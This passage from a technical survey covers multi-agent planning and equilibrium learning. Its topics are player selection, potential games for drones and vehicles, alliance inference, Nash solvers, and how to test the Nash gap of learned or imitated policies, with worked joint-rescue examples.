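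The network takes everyone's recent movements as input and gives each other player a weight between 0 and 1. During training, the weight scales that player's collision cost in the robot's game. A differentiable solver computes the equilibrium and how it would change with each weight. The training loss rewards good plans or accurate predictions, and penalises large groups and weights that aren't close to 0 or 1. After training, the robot keeps only the players whose weights exceed 0.5 and solves the smaller game.

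In simulations with ten players, the trained network selected an average of 2.75 players for the robot to model, including the robot itself. The robot's closest approach to another player averaged 0.50 metres, compared with 0.57 when it modelled all ten and 0.48 when it modelled only the players within 1.5 metres. Leaving players out therefore reduced safety somewhat, and the network was only slightly better than the distance rule.

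A second network infers where each player is heading. It learns from simulated games in which the true destinations are known. Inferring destinations made much more difference to the predictions than the choice of whom to model:

| Average position error in metres, ten players | True destinations | Inferred destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained selection, with positions and velocities | 0.250 | 0.477 |
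| Everyone within 1.5 metres | 0.244 | 0.478 |

Qiu and colleagues also tried 20 players, more than the network was trained on. They reduced the group to ten by distance because the network's input has a fixed size. They also supplied the true destinations in this test; the largest test with inferred destinations had ten players. In the prediction tests, the program still solved the full game to move the other players, so those tests measured accuracy, not time saved.

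This approach assumes that most players hardly matter, which is reasonable on a pavement but not in the joint-rescue game. Suppose all nine of Ann's companions help 90% of the time, and she models only two of them. She estimates the value of helping at 1.22, so she helps, but the true value is 0.58.

### Neighbours and potential games

If players affect only those nearby, they can divide one large game into many overlapping small ones. Williams, Chen and Mehr (2023), in *Distributed Potential iLQR*, do this for drones. Each drone has its own goal, and any two drones attach the same cost to being close to each other, so the whole group has a potential function. At each time step, a drone does the following:

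1. It connects any two drones whose predicted paths come close to each other.
2. It builds a smaller potential function that covers only itself and the drones connected to it.
3. It minimises this function, which gives a plan for everyone in its neighbourhood.
4. It carries out its own part and sends its new plan to the others.

In simulations with a time limit, the centralised version became unreliable at about six drones, while the distributed version still brought the drones close to their goals. Williams and colleagues also flew five real drones, using one laptop for all the computation. Each drone plans for its neighbours as well as for itself, and nothing forces those plans to match what the neighbours decide. Williams and colleagues leave open how the drones' separate planning problems affect one another. The method also needs the neighbours' goals as an input.

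*Imagined Potential Games* (2024) studies the harder case where players don't share their plans. Each agent solves its own planning problem. The paper reports that the agents show human-like behaviour, such as stepping back at a junction to let someone pass.

Equal collision costs are a strong assumption, since a cyclist worries more about a lorry than the lorry driver does about the cyclist. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption. In its model, all vehicles use the same function of distance for the cost of being close to another vehicle, but vehicle $i$ multiplies that cost by its own weight $\lambda_{ij}$ for vehicle $j$.

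Suppose Ann's weight for Bob is 1 and his weight for her is 3. Multiplying all of Ann's costs by 3 doesn't change which action is best for her, and it makes the two weights equal, so the game has an exact potential after rescaling. With two players and positive weights this always works. With Cara there as well, it works only if the weights have the same product in both directions around the triangle:

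$$\lambda_{AB}\,\lambda_{BC}\,\lambda_{CA} = \lambda_{AC}\,\lambda_{CB}\,\lambda_{BA}.$$

If Ann's weight for Bob is twice his weight for her, and the same holds for Bob with Cara and for Cara with Ann, the left side is eight times the right side and no rescaling can make the weights symmetric. In such cases, Hu and colleagues find the scaling that leaves the least asymmetry. Minimising the resulting function gives an $\alpha$-approximate Nash equilibrium, where $\alpha$ depends on the remaining asymmetry, the length of the game and the strength of the interactions. If the original weights are symmetric, the total cost of the selected equilibrium is at most twice the lowest total that full cooperation could achieve.

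Training is centralised and uses every vehicle's true costs, but afterwards each vehicle acts only on its own state. Agents that had separately learned slightly different weights would each minimise a different function.

Players who can talk may not need models of one another. In one of Lercher and colleagues' protocols for ships, each ship repeatedly announces its action and responds to what the others have announced, without needing to know their preferences or even which actions they have. The ships can still end up at a poor equilibrium, as players who took turns did in the joint-rescue game.

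### Inferring who is on whose side

With two players, an observer can ask whether they are cooperating or competing, but in a group of three, Ann may cooperate with Bob to compete with Cara. Shum and colleagues infer such alliances from behaviour.

Each hypothesis uses one or both of two kinds of planning. A player can respond selfishly to what it expects others to do, or several players can plan together as if a single agent controlled them and maximised the sum of their rewards. In the notation of the public-goods game, teammates give one another's payoffs a weight of $\omega = 1$. An example that combines the two is "Bob and Cara are working together against a naive Ann, and she is responding to that". The observer updates its beliefs over the hypotheses by Bayes' rule, assuming that players are more likely to choose better actions.

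The algorithm needed only a few observations to identify the relationships in simple spatial games, and its conclusions closely matched those of people who watched the same scenes. It infers who is working with whom, while the game defines the players' basic rewards.

Planning is simpler once the teams are known. Ten players in two teams of five effectively play a two-sided game, although each side still has $8^5 = 32{,}768$ joint actions. Finding the teams is the hard part, because three players can form teams in only 5 ways, but ten players can do so in 115,975, more than the 19,683 combinations of three profiles. Shum and colleagues suggest limiting the depth of reasoning, giving complicated hypotheses lower starting probabilities and searching the hypotheses by random sampling.

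### Solvers for larger games

Equilibrium solvers can handle several players if they know the payoffs. Gemp and colleagues describe ADIDAS, which approximated a Nash equilibrium of a game with 7 players and 21 actions each. The game's full payoff table has $7 \times 21^7$, or more than 12 billion, entries. ADIDAS samples entries as needed and never stores the whole table.

The method starts with very noisy players and computes their quantal response equilibrium. It then reduces the noise in steps, using gradient descent at each step to lower a measure of how far the players are from equilibrium. This also selects an equilibrium when there are several, but not necessarily a good one. In the joint-rescue game, when players choose at random, the expected payoff from helping is at most 0.75, so from the start they help less than half the time. Reducing the noise pushes the probability of helping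 towards zero, and the process ends with every player searching, regardless of the number of players.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent*, use gradient descent more directly. Their method keeps the rewards fixed and changes the players' strategies to lower the Nash gap, defined as the sum of the players' gains. (Goktas and colleagues lower the same quantity by changing the rewards.)

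The NashD method found close approximations to equilibria in random games with two to six players and up to ten actions each. It also gave the best results on nine types of game with three to five players from a standard collection. The proof of convergence requires payoffs that are convex in all the players' strategies together, so it doesn't cover the joint-rescue payoff, which is not convex because it contains the product of the players' probabilities of helping.

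The results on large random games are less impressive than they look. With six players and ten actions each, an action's expected payoff when the other five players choose at random is an average of 100,000 random numbers, so all actions are worth almost the same. If everybody chose at random, nobody could gain more than about 0.002 by deviating, on a scale from 0 to 1. This may explain why the approximation sometimes improved as the games grew.

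Neither solver is decentralised or learns rewards. In each, a single program controls all the strategies and has access to every player's payoffs. Each player could run its own copy of a solver on the rewards it had learned, but the copies would then solve different games.

*Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (Qin and Etesami, 2023) gives a fully decentralised alternative without reward models. Each player sees only its own state, actions and payoffs. The other players can affect its payoffs but not its state. For example, households might each charge their own battery but together determine the price of electricity. When all players have the same number of states and actions, the bound on the number of learning episodes grows roughly as $n^2$, so going from two players to ten multiplies it by about 25.

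This guarantee uses a weaker measure of distance from equilibrium, averaged over the whole run. Some weakening is necessary because games with one state per player are ordinary matrix games, where finding Nash equilibria is hard in the worst case. To prove that the policies themselves approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, Qin and Etesami assume that the game has a globally stable one. The joint-rescue game has no globally stable equilibrium because all-help and all-search are both strict equilibria. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) studies the same kind of game and proposes an application to robot navigation, where robots move independently but are jointly affected by congestion and collisions.

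### How many players the tests had

The largest test in the table below that inferred individual players' goals had ten players. Only one player inferred the others' goals, and it had to work out their destinations rather than their complete reward functions.

| Method | Players tested | Reward structure | Rewards learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind IRL (Wu and colleagues) | 2 | Shared task, different weights | Yes |
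| N-PACE (Soltanian and Zhang) | 2 | Separate costs of a known form | Yes, by both players during play |
| Level-2 inference (Khan and colleagues) | 2 | Separate targets | Yes, by an outside observer |
| MAMQL (Haynam and colleagues) | 2 and 4 | Separate rewards | Yes, from demonstrations |
| Planning for many profiles (Huang and colleagues) | 2 and 3 | Separate speeds, equal collision costs | Beliefs over listed profiles |
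| Equilibrium inference (Peters and colleagues) | Up to 5 | Separate costs | No |
| Distributed drone planner (Williams and colleagues) | 5 real drones, more in simulation | Separate goals, equal collision costs | No |
| NashD (Wang and colleagues) | 2 to 6 | Any | No |
| ADIDAS (Gemp and colleagues) | 7 | Any | No |
| SRPO (Qu and colleagues) | Up to 10 | Shared reward, private effort costs | No |
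| Player selection (Qiu and colleagues) | 4, 10 and 20 | Separate destinations, collision costs | Destinations only, with 4 and 10 players |

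## Testing whether the strategies are near an equilibrium

Most of the experiments described so far recorded rewards, collisions or prediction errors, which do not show whether a player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The Nash gap shows this, and anyone who can simulate the game and knows the true rewards can estimate it.

### Measuring the Nash gap

Let $\pi$ be the policies that the players ended up with. The test has five steps:

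1. Simulate many games with $\pi$ and average each player's total reward, which estimates $V_i(\pi)$.
2. Choose one player $i$ and keep the other players' policies fixed.
3. Train a new policy $\tilde\pi_i$ for player $i$ against them, using player $i$'s true reward.
4. Simulate new games with $\tilde\pi_i$ in place of $\pi_i$, and record the gain $\hat g_i = V_i(\tilde\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)$, or zero if it is negative.
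5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all $n$ players, then report both the largest gain and the sum.

If the players update their beliefs during the game, step 2 fixes the other players' whole rule for learning and acting, not their beliefs at one moment. The player's new policy can then gain from changing what the others believe, so the measured gain includes whatever the player could get by deception.

Step 3 is a single-player problem. In small games a computer can solve it exactly, and the experiments in *Learning Equilibria from Data* do this with value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state until the values settle. In large games, solving it exactly would take too long. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead trains an approximate best response with search and reinforcement learning. The resulting estimate of exploitability converges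 to the exact value in small games, and in large ones the method learned to exploit an agent trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's algorithm for board games.

Learned best responses can also guide training. *ApproxED* (2023) adjusts the players' strategies to reduce an approximate gap, in games including two- and three-player matching pennies. The final test should then use newly trained best responses, because the strategies may hold up only against those used in training.

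### A small gap with a poor outcome

Suppose each player in the three-player joint-rescue game helps with probability 0.8. Helping is then worth 0.96, as the previous section showed, so a player's average payoff is

$$0.8 \times 0.96 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.968.$$

The best response is to search, which pays 1. Each player could therefore gain 0.032 by deviating alone, and the sum of the gains is 0.096. By this measure the players are close to an equilibrium, yet each would get 1.5 if everyone always helped. Other probabilities of helping give these results:

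| Probability that each player helps | Average payoff | Best response | Gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Search | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | Search | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | Search | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 1.19 | Help | 0.022 |
| 1 | 1.50 | Help | 0 |

The gap is zero in both the first and last rows, so a test report should give the average payoffs next to the gap.

An approximate best response makes the gap look smaller than it is. If training stopped at a policy that still helps 40% of the time, it would earn 0.984, for a measured gain of 0.016, half the true gain. In general $\hat g_i \leq g_i$, apart from sampling error. A large measured gain therefore shows that the strategies are not close to an equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that the training failed. One remedy is to train several best responses by different methods and keep the best, then measure its gain in new games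 so that a lucky run doesn't inflate the result. A player's payoff in this example varies so much between rounds that a gain of 0.032 exceeds two standard errors only after about 1,600 simulated rounds.

### True and learned rewards

Measuring the gap under learned rewards can hide the errors the test should find. For example, Fu and colleagues' reduction guarantees a small gap under the learned rewards whether or not the players were in equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob always help while Cara always searches. A learner could conclude that Ann and Bob enjoy helping for its own sake. The gap under those rewards would be zero, but under the true rewards Ann could gain 1 by searching.

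The gap under the learned rewards is still useful for checking the solver. If it is large, the solver hasn't found an equilibrium even for the learned rewards. If it is small but the gap under the true rewards is large, the problem is errors in the reward models.

In a simulation, the experimenter knows every player's true reward. Outside a simulation, there may be nobody who knows them all, but each player knows its own reward and could measure how much it would gain by changing strategy if it had access to the others' actual policies. A player that instead simulates the others from its reward models would be testing its own assumptions.

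### Why copying an equilibrium is not enough

Comparing the players with recordings of a team that was in equilibrium can't replace computing best responses. The theory of multi-agent imitation learning, in which players copy recorded behaviour without estimating rewards, shows that players can behave like the recorded team without being in equilibrium themselves.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses a navigation app trained on recordings of an earlier version to explain the problem. If all drivers follow its recommendations, an app that copies the earlier version well will serve them about as well as that version did. But a driver who leaves the usual route may reach roads that the recordings never covered, where the new app could recommend anything.

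To see this in symbols, let $\pi^E$ be the recorded equilibrium and $\hat\pi$ the copy. Tang and colleagues' argument, written here for independent players, splits player $i$'s gain from switching to $\pi_i'$ into three parts:

$$V_i(\pi_i', \hat\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{V_i(\pi_i', \hat\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i', \pi^E_{-i})}_{\text{copying error after the deviation}} + \underbrace{V_i(\pi_i', \pi^E_{-i}) - V_i(\pi^E)}_{\text{gain against the original team}} + \underbrace{V_i(\pi^E) - V_i(\hat\pi)}_{\text{copying error without deviation}}.$$

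A player cannot gain by deviating against the original team, because $\pi^E$ is a Nash equilibrium. Accurate copying keeps the error without deviation small, but the error after a deviation depends on states that the original team may never have visited. Tang and colleagues prove that even a copy that exactly matches the team's frequencies of states and actions can leave a player with a gain from deviating that grows in proportion to the length of the game.

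*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* gives a three-state example in which Bob wins whatever Ann loses. Bob first chooses whether to end the game at 0 or enter a contest. In the contest, Ann has a safe action that always wins her 1. Her other action gives her either 0 or −12, depending on what Bob does. The original Ann plays safe, so Bob never enters the contest and it never appears in the recordings. A copy of Ann that has no data on the contest chooses between her two actions at random. Bob can enter the contest against this copy and win 5.5 on average, which a single recording of the contest would have prevented.

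Bob's deviation would have lost him 1 against the original Ann, so testing only deviations that made sense against the original team may not reveal the weakness. A tester must train best responses against the copy.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that if the recordings cover every state, a copy with the same frequencies of states and actions is an exact equilibrium. Even with full coverage, matching the state frequencies alone is not enough. They construct a two-player game with identical rewards in which a copy visits every state exactly as often as the original team but has a Nash gap of at least $\frac{5}{3}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 16.7, and the largest possible gap is 20.

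The recordings still need to cover the states when rewards are learned first. If the rarest state has probability $\beta$ in the recordings, Tang and colleagues' guarantees for joint behaviour cloning and joint IRL both loosen in proportion to $1/\beta$. A reward model lets a player plan in a state it has never seen, but the plan will be good only if the rewards that matter there can be inferred from the recordings.

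### How much data a copy needs

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation. In each recorded state, the copy uses every action as often as the original player did, and in other states it chooses at random. *Learning Equilibria from Data* bounds the resulting gap for two-player zero-sum games. With probability at least $1-\delta$, after $N$ recorded trajectories,

$$\text{gap} \leq C(\hat\pi)\, \frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{|S|\, A_{\max} \log^2(2|S|/\delta)}{N}},$$

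where the gap is the sum of both players' gains and $A_{\max}$ is the larger number of actions. The coefficient $C(\hat\pi)$ measures coverage. Let one player play a best response to the copy while the other follows the recorded equilibrium. For each state, divide how often it occurs in this play by how often it occurs in the recordings, and take the largest ratio. $C(\hat\pi)$ adds these largest ratios for the two players. It is infinite if a best response leads to a state that the recordings lack.

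The guarantee is weak even with perfect coverage. For 10 states, three actions each, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the lowest possible coefficient of 2, it requires about 2.8 billion trajectories to ensure a gap below 1. Cloning can do much better in practice. In a random game of this size where play could start in any state, it converged faster than the paper's more elaborate method.

More data can't make up for missing states. Let $C(\pi^E)$ be the coefficient for best responses to the recorded equilibrium. If $C(\pi^E)$ is infinite, then for every method that learns from fixed recordings there is a game in which the expected gap is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, even if the method has unlimited data and knows the transition rule.

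The later paper shows that a finite $C(\pi^E)$ isn't enough either. In the contest example, this coefficient is finite because Bob's best response to the original Ann is to stay out. The number of recordings needed depends instead on $C_{\max}$, which covers best responses to every possible policy. Any method needs on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ recordings to guarantee a gap of $\varepsilon$, while cloning needs at most on the order of $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$. The paper calls cloning rate-optimal because its dependence on $\varepsilon$ is the best possible. In the paper's experiment with the contest, cloning got worse as $C_{\max}$ rose from 1 to 4 and failed when $C_{\max}$ was infinite, although $C(\pi^E)$ never changed.

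A learner can avoid these coefficients if it can ask the original players what they would do in any state it reaches. The two papers compare as follows:

| Method | What it needs | Data for a gap of $\varepsilon$ grows as | Effect of halving $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Recordings with finite $C_{\max}$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times the data |
| MAIL-BRO | Answers from the original players, and a solver that supplies best responses | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 16 times |
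| MURMAIL | Answers from the original players | $1/\varepsilon^8$ | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | Answers from the original players | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |

MURMAIL, from the first paper, repeatedly trains an opponent to reach states where the copy differs most from the original player, and obtains the right action there. MAIL-WARM, from the second paper, first explores by training one player to reach each state at each time step while the other follows the equilibrium. It then records the equilibrium player's actions along the way and clones them.

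*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* tests the methods on a two-player race on a three-by-three grid with 72 states. Cloning never closed the gap, even when the recordings mixed several equilibria to improve coverage. Both interactive methods reduced it, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer answers than MURMAIL.

*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for coverage by describing states with features, so that a copy can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. On the same grid, cloning closed the gap with features from a linear neural network but not with features based on the players' relative positions. Good features can therefore replace some data, but it is hard to know in advance which features will work.

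### What the theory covers for n players

The main theorems in both Freihaut papers concern two players with opposite interests, and the appendices extend them to $n$-player general-sum games. *Learning Equilibria from Data* only sketches its extension, defining the gap as the sum of the players' gains. The bound for cloning has an extra factor of $n$ and depends on the sum of the players' numbers of actions, not on the number of joint actions. The number of answers that MURMAIL needs grows as $n^2$.

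The later paper proves a corollary for MAIL-WARM. The text describes the bound's growth with the number of players as quadratic, but the bound contains $n^4$, so going from two players to ten multiplies it by 625. The paper defines the gap as the largest gain but bounds the sum of the gains. This also bounds the gap, since the largest gain can't exceed the sum. Neither paper reports an experiment with more than two players.

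*Learning Equilibria from Data* calls its algorithms decentralised because each inner learning problem has only one active player, with the others' policies fixed. This avoids a search over joint actions. The players don't learn fully independently, though, because training requires someone who can run all the policies together and get answers from every original player. The players never infer one another's rewards.

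Copying the recorded players doesn't require selecting an equilibrium, because the recordings all come from the same one. This would not work if the recordings came from different equilibria. For example, if half the recorded three-player rescue teams always helped and half always searched, each copy would help half the time, independently of the others, and could gain 0.31 by always searching.

Bergerault and colleagues prove a bound for $n$ players, but only for equilibria in which each player's strategy is best whatever the others do, as in the public-goods game. If the absolute differences between each copied policy's action probabilities and the original's sum to at most $\varepsilon$ on average, the largest gain is at most $2n\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 4 for two players and 20 for ten. The gain can never exceed 20, so the bound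 is uninformative for ten players.

For general games, computing the smallest gap compatible with a given copying error is PPAD-hard, even when the game is known. Measuring the gap of one set of policies is easier because it requires solving only $n$ single-player problems. This is a good reason to run the test instead of inferring the gap from how well the players match the data.

### Checks for other failures

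The Nash gap describes one fixed group of players. Four further checks change the group or its assumptions.

Exchanging players between separately trained teams, as Qu and colleagues did, tests how well they play with unfamiliar partners. Suppose one pair of rescuers has learned to help and another to search. Both pairs have a gap of zero, but a helper who joins a searcher gets 0. If players do well with their training partners and badly with strangers, they have probably learned a convention that strangers don't share. If their scores recover after a few rounds, they can infer what a new partner is doing. If not, their models of others aren't helping them.

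The partners or opponents should also vary in skill, because testing against weak opponents alone can make a strategy look nearly perfect when it isn't. Viano and colleagues tested copies of a perfect Connect Four player, who can always force a win when moving first. The copy trained with their interactive method won 97% of games against the weakest opponent, a very noisy solver, but only 21% against an approximate best response. The copy trained by plain cloning won 54% and 0% respectively.

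One test is to delete a partner's true reward profile from the player's list and run the game again. It is a warning sign if the player becomes certain while its forecasts stay wrong. In the earlier example, where Bob helps 60% of the time and Ann becomes sure that he is keen, she expects 18 helpful acts in 20 rounds but sees about 12. A keen Bob would help 12 times or fewer in only about one in 2,400 such runs, so Ann could detect the problem by comparing her forecasts with what happened. If she doesn't, the method is safe only where the designers can list every goal that a partner might have. If removing the profile makes no difference, the remaining profiles may predict the same behaviour in this task, so the test should be repeated in another task.

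**Varying the starting beliefs.** This test keeps the true rewards fixed and changes only what the players believe at the start. If Ann and Bob each use the keen and reluctant profiles from before, and both start with a 70% belief that the other is keen, helping is worth 1.04, so both help and keep helping. If both start at 50%, both search and keep searching. If Ann starts at 70% and Bob at 50%, they choose different actions for two rounds and then both search. The rewards are the same in all three cases, so the starting beliefs determine which equilibrium the players reach. The designers then have to justify those beliefs or give the players another way to agree on an equilibrium.

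**Raising the number of players.** Repeat the whole test with larger groups, recording the computing time as well as the gap and the payoffs. Small groups can be misleading. If everyone in the joint-rescue game helps 80% of the time, the results are:

| Players | Average payoff | Largest gain | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.040 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.032 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.54 |
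| 10 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 6.39 |

The largest gain falls slightly from two players to three, but at five it is almost ten times as large. When performance drops like this, running the same solver with the true rewards helps locate the cause. If the drop disappears, errors in the reward models are adding up across players. If it remains, the difficulty lies in the solver or in the game itself. If computing time multiplies with each added player, a step probably still goes through joint actions or joint beliefs.
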